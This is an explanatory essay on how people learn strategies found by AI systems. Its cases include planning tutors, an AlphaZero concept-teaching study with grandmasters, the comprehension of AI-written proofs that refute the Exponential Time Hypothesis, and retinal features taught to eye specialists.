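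Changing the number of moves would work better. With seven moves, taking three losses first can earn 1,450 points, while collecting 200 each time earns 1,400. With six moves, taking the losses first earns 1,050, while collecting 200 each time earns 1,200. A player who understood the strategy would abandon it in the six-move game.

### When people know the strategy but can't carry it out

Brinkmann and colleagues needed ten rounds of pilot studies to find a strategy that people could learn but wouldn't discover on their own. In the first round, participants failed to repeat the strategy even after seeing it. The researchers then gave people more time and a written description of the strategy, but only 4 of 10 could reproduce it in play or in words. Next they added more opportunities to watch and try, and 2 of 10 "somewhat learned" it. Making the written strategy more prominent did not significantly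 improve the results.

Most people learned the strategy only after the researchers simplified the task and made the difference in points clearer. But some people then discovered it by themselves, so the researchers hid the parts of the network that players had not yet reached. In the next pilot, 3 of 10 people understood the strategy but had trouble carrying it out, partly because it still required an exact number of losses. In the final version, players only had to take every loss on offer, and 9 of 20 people in the last pilot did so without a mistake.

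These groups were tiny, and the researchers often changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much any one change helped. But the pilots do show that people can read a correct statement of a strategy, sometimes even understand it, yet fail to use it minutes later.

### One-line tips in a virtual kitchen

Short written advice can help people who have time to try it. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) describes an online game in which players managed a kitchen that had to produce four burgers as quickly as possible. A chef, a sous-chef and a server could each chop, cook or plate, but at different speeds. Players often had to choose between giving a worker a job they did slowly and leaving them idle until a better one came up, much as the repair shop does with Rosa.

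The researchers recorded people playing and calculated how to play perfectly. They then searched for the one-line tip that would help most. Let *Q(s, a)* be the total reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing perfectly afterwards. The estimated benefit of a tip is the sum of

*Q(s, action in the tip)* − *Q(s, action the player took)*

over all the recorded decisions to which the tip applies. This favours tips that correct expensive mistakes over tips that correct common but harmless ones.

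In the harder version of the game, 1,011 new players completed two rounds with all three workers and then four without the chef. During those four rounds, one group saw no tip and the others saw one of three:

- "Server should cook twice", which the researchers had calculated with the formula.
- "Server should cook once", the tip that earlier players most often recommended.
- "Sous-chef should plate twice", which came from a simpler method that imitated frequent actions in perfect play.

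The calculated tip seems wrong because the server is slow at cooking, but 19% of the players who saw it played the final round perfectly, compared with under 1% in every other group. Players without a tip took four rounds to reach the level that players with the calculated tip reached in one. In an easier version where the chef stayed, the calculated tip raised the share of perfect final rounds from 24% to 35%.

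The tip about plating made players slower than no tip at all, even though it describes part of perfect play. The published version of the study, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), explains that people who follow a good tip may make poor decisions afterwards if they don't adjust the rest of their plan.

Many players distrusted the calculated tip at first. One wrote, "At first I didn't follow it because it seemed counter intuitive". The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, but players still followed the tip from earlier players more often. That tip, to have the server cook once, was popular because it recommended what people would have done anyway. People who saw no tip had the server cook once about as often.

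Players also improved beyond what the calculated tip told them. None of the tips mentioned that perfect play requires the server to chop once, but players who saw the calculated tip were more likely than the others to have the server do this. Bastani and colleagues argue that these players combined the tip with their own experience. Some of these improvements may follow almost automatically from the tip, since a server who is busy cooking can't plate and somebody else has to, but players still had to work that out.

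This didn't test whether players could use the strategy on new cases, though. The tip stayed on the screen, and all four rounds without the chef were identical, so players could improve by remembering which moves had worked. To test transfer, the researchers would have had to remove the tip and change the workers or the orders.

### Planning strategies, from a game to a road trip

The psychologist Falk Lieder's group has tested transfer more directly. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a game in which players move a spider three steps through a web to collect money. Players pay a dollar to reveal each hidden amount. Amounts at the first step are small, but those at the last step range from −$48 to +$48.

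An AI method calculated the best way to plan. Players should look at the possible end points first and stop as soon as they find a 48. They should work backwards from the ends only if looking at all of them doesn't settle the choice. An automated tutor taught people this strategy over ten practice rounds. When they looked in the wrong place, the tutor made them wait several seconds and highlighted where they should have looked. They then took a test without the tutor.

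In the scores below, 0 is what a player would get by choosing a path at random and 100 is the score of the best strategy, or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Practised with the tutor | Practised without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same game | 94.4 | 77.0 | 17.4 |
| A flight-planning game with five steps | 74.6 | 57.5 | 17.1 |
| The flight-planning game a day later | 81.2 | 57.6 | 23.6 |
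| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 43.9 | 8.3 |

The flight-planning game tests near transfer, and the benefit was still there a day later. The road trip tests far transfer. Participants looked up hotel prices by typing city names into a search engine, and the trip had to end in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so it again made sense to check the end points first.

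Nearly everyone who had the tutor learned to start at the end in the spider game, but they did so on only 46% of the road trips, compared with 39% for people who had practised without feedback. The difference was small even though Callaway and colleagues had asked everyone beforehand how the lesson from the game might apply to planning a road trip. The researchers expect even less transfer in ordinary life, where people wouldn't meet both tasks in the same experiment.

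Starting at the end was also fairly familiar, since people who practised without feedback did it in 66% of test rounds of the original game. In another version of the game, large amounts were equally likely at every step, so the best strategy was much less obvious. The tutor raised scores there from 59.0 to 77.2, but most of the time people did better without having learned that strategy. Tutored people used a strategy resembling it only 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for people who practised without feedback.

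In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the tutor's strategy in a new setting where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues infer that people had learned a specific way of planning rather than the structure that made it useful.

### Demonstration, practice and explanation

Callaway and colleagues also tested which part of the tutor's feedback mattered. They assigned 417 people to practise with no feedback (test score 75.8), only the waiting penalty (77.7), only the information about where to look (71.8), or both (87.5). Only the combination was significantly better than practice without feedback. People learned nothing measurable from seeing what they should have done if they lost no time by ignoring it. This information didn't include reasons, so a fuller explanation might have worked better.

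A strategy that is easy to describe can still be hard to teach. *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) reports an experiment on choosing between projects. The paper calls the strategy relatively easy to understand, describe and execute, but people rarely did the hardest part, which was to keep re-evaluating the current project. Those who had trained with a tutor did this in 11% of test trials, compared with 7% for those without one.

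Demonstrations worked in the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, after written instructions had largely failed in the pilots. But the final task was easier, and participants also repeated the moves, tried each network themselves and saw how their scores compared. The kitchen tips used only words, and they helped players who could test them over several rounds. Demonstrations and short written advice can therefore both help people who also get to practise and see their results. It is unclear which works better, because none of these experiments compared them using the same task and the same amount of practice.

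Teaching that responds to the learner may also transfer better than fixed text. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which students who had needed help did better on the next topic if they had talked with a human tutor or a supervised AI tutor than if they had read prewritten hints. The repair shop's owner would probably benefit more from writing a few schedules of her own and seeing how many vans come back late than from reading a longer explanation of the schedule.

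## What did chess grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

The people in those experiments were not experts, and the researchers already knew the strategies they were teaching. In a harder test, described in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero without knowing in advance what they were, then taught them to four of the strongest chess players in the world. The four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 new ones afterwards.

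DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The study first appeared as a preprint. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is more cautious and reports the number of puzzles each player solved instead of percentages.

### Finding an idea that has no name

AlphaZero chooses its moves in two steps. A neural network processes the position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then plays out many possible continuations and picks the best. For each position, the network produces thousands of internal numbers called *activations*. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already shown that many ideas human players use can be read from these activations. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that human players don't have.

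The researchers looked for plans that take several moves. In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks point at Black's weakened king. Most players would keep attacking, but AlphaZero pulls the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and takes the pressure off Black, but no other plan keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues represent each idea as a *concept vector*, a list of weights with one weight for each activation. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find a vector, they take a line that AlphaZero chose and a line that it considered and rejected, and look for weights that score the chosen line higher at every move. Many sets of weights will do this, so they take the one that uses as little weight as possible:

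minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

Here *v* is the concept vector, *z*⁺ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and making it small pushes most of them to zero. In practice, a further condition must exclude the all-zero vector, which would satisfy every inequality.

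Suppose a network has only three activations. After one move they are (5, 2, 7) in the chosen line and (1, 4, 3) in the rejected one. After two moves they are (6, 3, 5) and (2, 1, 8). The first activation is higher in the chosen line both times, so the vector (1, 0, 0) scores that line higher after each move, as required. The vector (0, 0, 1) fails because the third activation is higher after one move but lower after two. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, and far too many vectors fit a single pair of lines. They therefore also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off at later moves.

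Sometimes the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece. The chosen line should then contain less of the concept, so the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

Schut and colleagues also narrowed their search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo chess rating scale, which means an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one, so the ideas that separate the two are ones AlphaZero learned late. Within the network, they searched two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. Schut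 and colleagues treat this as informal evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack, and a 5% difference doesn't support a much stronger claim.

A concept vector might correlate with AlphaZero's choice without causing it, and it has no description. The researchers had to try teaching it to find out whether it corresponds to anything useful.

### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

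Most vectors found this way are of no use. Some stand for things every good player knows, and others fit only a single position.

The first filter tests whether another AI system can learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected positions where AlphaZero's chosen line again scores higher on the vector than a rejected one. As a student, they used the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than a fifth of these positions, so that the student could play chess but hadn't learned the concept. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

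This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing the student, so it probably doesn't mean that students tried and failed to learn all those concepts.

The filter included a control group of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so they also had a much stronger teacher to imitate. Students trained on a concept's positions learned to handle new examples of that concept faster than the control group did. Fifty passes through a small set of these positions taught them as much about the concept as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have. But they also improved more than the control group on random positions, so some of what they learned went beyond the concept.

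The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in which activations vary in grandmasters' games, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They then rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from a limited number of directions of one kind or the other:

novelty = error using grandmasters' directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

A concept passed this filter if the value was positive for every number of directions the researchers allowed. It removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. Of every thousand candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

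"Novel" therefore means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games when AlphaZero's network represents both. An idea that players know well but seldom get the chance to use could count as novel. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, and that describing a new concept in ordinary words will make it sound like an old one.

The teachability filter also uses a network in place of a human learner. Nobody knows whether the filter selects concepts that people can learn, because the grandmasters never saw any that it rejected.

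### The lesson

The preprint names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each has won a world title in classical chess, women's classical chess or blitz, a much faster form of the game. The journal version identifies them by number instead of name.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles for each concept by choosing a move in a given position. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the lines that justified it. In the third, they solved four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the players which puzzles illustrated the same concept.

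The players completed all three phases at home. They had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third, or seven to ten minutes per puzzle. They also wrote down what they were thinking. Few transfer tests are as strict as this one, which, according to the preprint, gave no credit to a player who found AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason.

### A bishop that takes a detour

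In one puzzle, from early in a game, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural move that follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black can chase it off by pushing a pawn one square. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that one black pawn has advanced.

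The pawn's advance has left a gap in the shelter around Black's king, so the detour has a purpose even though it looks pointless. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players value a queen at 9 points and those two pieces at 6 together, so this is normally a serious loss. Here White comes out ahead because Black's king is vulnerable, but the same exchange would lose White the game if the pawn had not moved.

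The solution to a second puzzle for the same concept is a quiet queen move. It prepares White to push the pawn in front of its own king and let Black take it, which opens the board at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster solved two of four new ones.

Schut and colleagues describe this success in the most detail, but on its own it could easily be luck. If the player would have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles whatever happened in between, a random division of the puzzles would put both in the last phase 3 times in 14, or 21% of the time.

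It's also hard to tell what the player learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using short-term threats against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving where the pieces stand. They admit that how the two puzzles are related is not immediately clear. When they compared the vector with those of known chess concepts, they found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. These descriptions are too loose for a player to choose a move from, so if the player did learn the concept, it was from the examples.

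The preprint also describes a failure. In the first phase, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn push to g4. In the last phase, the player considered AlphaZero's move, a pawn push to a4 on the far side of the board, but rejected it. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and report that players often named AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

### How strong the result is

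| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's results are slightly inconsistent. Seven of 15 would be a rise of 9 percentage points, but the journal's table gives a rise of 6. That rise and the preprint's figure of 44% both fit 7 of 16.

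All four players improved. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, the probability of all four improving would be (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. That is weak evidence, and the fourth player gained only one puzzle.

The total number of puzzles solved is stronger evidence, because it reflects how much each player improved. The rise from 25% to 47% is about 2.4 standard errors. If each player would have solved the same puzzles in either the first or the last phase, a random division of the puzzles would produce a gap this large only two or three times in a hundred. Because the puzzles were assigned at random, this calculation already allows for the possibility that the last set happened to be easier.

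Schut and colleagues analyse the results by concept instead. Players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. They gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the journal version gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero. But the standard error can't be that small. An average of 0.85 across 13 concepts means a total gain of 11 puzzles. The standard error is smallest if that total is spread as evenly as possible, with five rises of two puzzles, three rises of one and two falls of one. Even then it is 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Calculating the true figure requires the individual answers, which Schut and colleagues withhold to protect the players' privacy.

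The first player, who solved none of the original puzzles, accounts for 5 of the 11 additional solutions. The other three went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily explain. It would be unfair to discard the best result after seeing it, but the finding is fragile because it depends so much on one player.

In the published abstract, Schut and colleagues call the test a "preliminary human study" and the result a proof of concept. They also write that statistical conclusions would require a larger study, although they describe the average gain as statistically significant in the same paper. The preprint's abstract made the stronger claim that they had shown learning from AlphaZero to be possible. Kim, who worked on the chess study, later co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim,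 2025), which calls the concepts "alien, but learnable" and mentions none of these reservations.

### Other reasons the scores could have risen

The players probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves during the study. It is harder to establish that they improved because they had learned the concepts, since no comparable players solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson. The tests on student networks did include such a comparison.

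Some of the gain could come from practice, since by the last phase the players had spent three hours on unusual puzzles and knew what to expect. The lesson may also have primed them to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general, a possibility raised in the journal version but not in the preprint. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero ignored the obvious attack or gave away material, a player might start to distrust the natural move in every puzzle.

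Schut and colleagues reply that top players are harder to prime than weaker ones because they constantly look for hidden ideas. This is reasonable up to a point, but the grandmaster who got the bishop puzzle chose the natural move, and the lesson then showed that player a stranger move that AlphaZero preferred.

The remark about overthinking makes priming more plausible. If players often thought of AlphaZero's move and rejected it, they could have raised their scores just by being more willing to play strange moves. That would be closer to acceptance bias than to better judgment. The puzzles came from positions where AlphaZero's plan was hard to find, so this willingness would tend to help, and the test showed little about how often it would hurt.

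*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, raises a different doubt. Strong players often recognize a familiar idea in a position but don't play it because they miss a crucial move later in the line. The bishop's detour is a good example. Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea. The hard part is seeing, several moves ahead, that losing the queen works out well if the pawn is on one square but is disastrous if it is on the next. On this view, the grandmasters missed the move because AlphaZero calculates better than they do.

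That may well explain the low scores in the first phase. It is a less convincing explanation for the improvement, since players don't get much better at calculating in an afternoon. But the lesson might have helped them decide which lines to spend their limited time on, which is useful for a grandmaster to learn even if it isn't a new concept.

Researchers could make a fairer comparison by giving some players AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions and then setting everyone the same new puzzles. With so few grandmasters available, researchers could also teach each player only two of four concepts and test all four. If scores rose equally on studied and unstudied concepts, the players would have learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. The student networks suggest that players could learn a mixture of specific concepts and general style.

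### What "correct" meant

Players scored a point for choosing the same move as AlphaZero. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its choice is usually a good guide to the best move. But according to the preprint, the researchers didn't check how much better that move was than the alternatives. In some puzzles a grandmaster may have found a move that was nearly as good and received no point. This would lower scores in both phases and make the comparison noisier, without favouring either.

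The rule about reasoning could favour the last phase, because someone had to judge whether a player's written reasons were wrong. A marker who knew that an answer came from that phase, and hoped the lesson had worked, might have read it more generously. The usual precaution is to hide the phase from the marker.

Agreeing with AlphaZero more often also doesn't necessarily make someone a better chess player. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero tries to play the best move regardless of its opponent, while people can exploit an opponent's limited time, energy or strength. A queen sacrifice that is correct if followed by perfect play might be a bad choice for someone with four minutes left on the clock. The study didn't follow the players into real games, so it can't show whether the lesson helped them there.

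Schut and colleagues also didn't test how long the learning lasted, as Callaway and colleagues did with one of their planning games. The new puzzles had to satisfy the same inequalities as the ones the players had studied, so they tested only near transfer, meaning transfer to closely similar problems. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. It examines a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level in ordinary chess but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Some of that network's skill evidently depends on familiar arrangements. The grandmasters could have learned AlphaZero's ideas in an equally limited form, and the puzzles wouldn't have shown it.

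Nobody asked the players when an idea would stop working, either. A researcher could test this with the bishop puzzle by showing the position with the black pawn still on its starting square and asking whether White should give up the queen. A player who had understood the detour would say no, while one who had only learned that AlphaZero often sacrifices queens might say yes.

### Teaching without words

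The grandmasters saw moves but received no verbal explanation of what the moves had in common. Schut and colleagues chose this method because automatically written explanations can go wrong and because chess players are used to learning from puzzles grouped by theme. The result is therefore evidence about teaching by demonstration, and it can't show whether a fluent written explanation from an AI system would have taught the players anything.

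A short paragraph explaining AlphaZero's strategy might well have been useless. Hewitt and colleagues consider the summary that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position. This is true, but it covers so many games that it hardly helps anyone predict or trust a particular move. A full record of the network's calculations is exact but equally unhelpful. They propose inventing words for concepts between these two levels of detail, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin", which let them discuss positions without describing each pattern from scratch.

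We can learn a little from the players' comments about what they took from the lines. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", which mainly shows approval. A comment on the quiet queen move is more informative. The grandmaster wrote that it stops a black knight from reaching a strong square, protects a pawn, and puts the queen on a better square in case White later pushes the pawn in front of the king. A player could look for these reasons in another position. But the comment also refers to a line that AlphaZero had supplied, so the grandmaster may have been partly summarizing what they had just read.

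Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. The player who preferred the direct bishop move could then find out what goes wrong after it, which the printed lines might not show. Kim and colleagues go further and imagine a conversational version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, introduce a concept under an invented name such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone.

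A tutor that answers players' questions might teach better than a page of moves, but it would be harder to evaluate. Each player would receive a different explanation, so if one improved more than another, researchers would struggle to tell which part of the conversation was responsible.

The original study is difficult for anyone outside DeepMind to repeat. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles but can't release AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends their method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The paper's code is public, so other researchers can use it to look for concepts, though they would still have to find grandmasters who can each give five hours.

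## How is understanding tested when the strategy is a proof or a scientific finding?

The chess study counted AlphaZero's move as correct without checking how much better it was than the alternatives. In mathematics, a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean by verifying that every step follows from earlier ones. The person running the program doesn't need to know what the proof is about, so a proof can be correct beyond reasonable doubt even if nobody understands it.

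Somebody still has to read the statement of the theorem, because people may translate it into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one they meant (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). Gasarch also mentions three researchers who argue that a Lean version does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. In such a case, a reader could fully understand the prose proof and learn an argument that no computer has checked.

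### Seven questions about one proof

Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, set out how to test whether a student understands a proof. Their model has seven types of question. The classic proof that √2 is not a fraction of two whole numbers is short enough to illustrate them all:

1. Suppose √2 = *a*/*b*, a fraction in lowest terms.
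2. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a*² is even.
3. Therefore *a* is even.
4. Write *a* = 2*c*. Then 4*c*² = 2*b*², so *b*² = 2*c*², and *b* is even too.
5. If *a* and *b* are both even, the fraction was not in lowest terms, which is a contradiction.

| Type of question | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Is 6/4 in lowest terms? | No, 2 divides both numbers. |
| Logical status | Why does line 1 assume that √2 is a fraction? | To derive a contradiction from it. |
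| Justification | Why does line 3 follow from line 2? | The square of an odd number is odd. |
| Main idea | How does the proof work, in one sentence? | If √2 were a fraction, nobody could ever reduce it to lowest terms. |
| Structure | What does line 4 need from line 3? | That *a* is even, so that *a* = 2*c*. |
| Transfer | How would you prove that √3 is not a fraction? | Replace "even" with "divisible by 3" throughout. |
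| Examples | Illustrate line 3 with two numbers. | 6² = 36 is even, and 7² = 49 is odd. |

The first three types of question are local, so a line or two is enough to answer them, and the other four concern the proof as a whole. Lean checks the justifications but can't identify the main idea.

A good second transfer question is whether the same method works for √4. A student who has only picked up the pattern will replace "even" with "divisible by 4" and "prove" that √4 is not a fraction, although it equals 2. The argument fails at line 3, because 4 divides 2² but doesn't divide 2.

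These tests are harder than they look. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a University of Edinburgh blog post, reports that third-year students averaged around 75% on multiple-choice questions based on the model. If each question had four options, students could average 75% by knowing two-thirds of the answers and guessing the rest. Mejia Ramos writes in *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level* that even mathematics majors have great difficulty learning from the proofs in their lectures and textbooks.

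The seven types of question may not measure seven separate abilities. In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2020) had people summarise a proof that was in front of them, and judges compared the summaries in pairs. Davies argues that proof comprehension is a single dimension in early undergraduate mathematics, so a short test could be enough at that level. This may not hold for a long proof from an AI system, because a reader might verify every line of a hundred pages and still be unable to state the main idea.

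### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The logic problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of *n* switches satisfies every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. Ten switches have 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, possible settings, and a few hundred switches have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

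In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm needs at least *c*ⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some constant *c* greater than 1. Researchers relied on this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), to show that hundreds of other problems are hard.

In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. According to Aaronson (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*), so the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

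OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand and verify the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (Xu, 2026). The team wrote a clearer version before the release and planned a working group to produce one that people could read in full.

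Experts have had similar trouble with other AI proofs. OpenAI's system proved a stronger form of a theorem that Yuen had proved in 2016. Yuen presumed the new proof was correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly existed, but still needed time to digest it (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*).

### What researchers did with the refutation

About a month after the announcements, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released an 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes it as simpler than the originals. Simplifying a proof is a sign of understanding because people usually have to know what a step does before they can remove it.

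Generalising a proof resembles the transfer question about √3. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) shows that a similar method can count the settings that satisfy exactly *j* rules, for every *j*. This refutes a second conjecture, about satisfying as many rules as possible. That refutation already followed from either original proof by a known technique, but neither paper had stated it.

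*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) works out which assumptions the old hardness results need. It shows that a conjecture from 1990 is equivalent to a weaker version of ETH, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power *n*^(1−ε) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this weaker version. For *n* = 2¹⁰⁰, dividing *n* by √log₂ *n* makes the exponent 10 times smaller, but an algorithm that broke the weaker version with ε = 0.1 would have to make it about 1,000 times smaller. The paper also shows that the usual method of proving problems hard still works under this conjecture.

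Understanding the refutation also means knowing its limits. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems to which the refutation does not evidently extend, mostly because the points in a solution must form one connected piece of a network. Expressing that requirement as a 3-SAT puzzle naturally takes about *n* log *n* switches instead of *n*. Replacing *n* with *n* log *n* in the expression *n*/√log *n* gives roughly *n*√log *n*, which is larger than *n*, so the saving disappears.

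In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules), which OpenAI's paper doesn't state. A good prediction question would therefore ask what the algorithm does with a million switches. A reader who remembers only that AI found a faster way to solve 3-SAT will probably get it wrong. Szeider also read the theorem in Lean and confirmed that it states the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH.

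### Why a simpler proof is weaker evidence than a test

These papers show that some people, with the tools they had, could do more with the refutation than repeat it. They don't show how well readers in general understood it, because they come only from people who chose to write a follow-up. Nobody counted the experts who opened OpenAI's proof and gave up, so five good follow-up papers could come from ten readers or from a thousand.

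Mazor and Pass write that the main ideas are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and formalise proof sketches. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026), a follow-up about counting solutions, acknowledges using both ChatGPT and Claude to explore proof ideas. There is nothing wrong with such help, but it makes a finished paper a poor measure of what its authors could do alone. Producing a readable proof may not even require a person who understands it. Gasarch reports that his co-blogger, Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a better-written version of another AI proof and received one.

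People can also find a new proof without understanding the old one. Once people know that ETH is false, they can stop trying to prove it and look for a fast algorithm. Mazor and Pass call their proof an alternative, so it is better evidence that they understand their own argument than that they understand OpenAI's.

An anonymous mathematician, in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), argues that written work can no longer show whether someone understands an AI proof, because AI writes better than people do. The mathematician proposes that colleagues explain results to each other live. Speakers would then have to explain without the AI's help, and a listener could ask about √4 or its equivalent. But a fluent speaker might impress the listener, and without a baseline nobody would know how much the speaker had learned from the proof.

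A controlled test could use graduate students who know algorithms but haven't followed the news about ETH. A researcher would randomly give each student OpenAI's rewritten proof, the proof by Mazor and Pass, or only the theorem statement. The researcher would then take away the text and any AI, and ask every student about a million switches and about connected solutions. The scores would show whether students learn more from the shorter proof.

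In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) recalls analysing what programmers said aloud while maintaining code to study how they understood it. Mathematicians could be tested in a similar way, by thinking aloud while they adapt a proof to a new problem. This would reveal some guesses and borrowed phrases that a polished answer hides.

The test that takes longest is whether the ideas turn out to be useful. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in 372 AI-written papers that OpenAI released, they could use those ideas to do all sorts of new things. Doing so would be far transfer, but it could take years, and AI systems may apply the ideas first.

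### Teaching eye specialists what a model found

A scientific finding can be checked against new observations as well as against the model that produced it. For example, eye specialists can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, but image models can. Given one photograph from a male patient and one from a female patient, a model trained on about 1.8 million photographs correctly identifies which is which 97% of the time.

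Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what such models detect and teach it to people. They trained a smaller model, which ranked 66% of pairs correctly on one set of photographs and 73% on another. They then identified 14 possible differences between male and female eyes by studying maps of the regions that influenced the model and photographs altered so that the model rated them more male or more female.

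Nine of the 14 held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine also held up on another 400. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more nodes (points where vessels fork or end), and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker. These checks show that the differences exist, but not whether the model relied on them.

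The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female eye, and picked the male one without being told whether they were right. Next, they took a lesson of about 15 minutes, watching a short presentation of the signs and practising on 50 pairs with feedback. Finally, they did another 100 pairs without feedback.

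| Group | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Every pair contained one male and one female eye, so a tendency to answer "male" could not raise anyone's score. Both groups started no better than chance and ended about as accurate as the model. There was no untrained control group, but repeating the test without feedback would probably not raise accuracy by 14 percentage points. The paper does not specify whether the pairs in the final test were new to the participants, which matters most for the 50 pairs whose answers they had seen.

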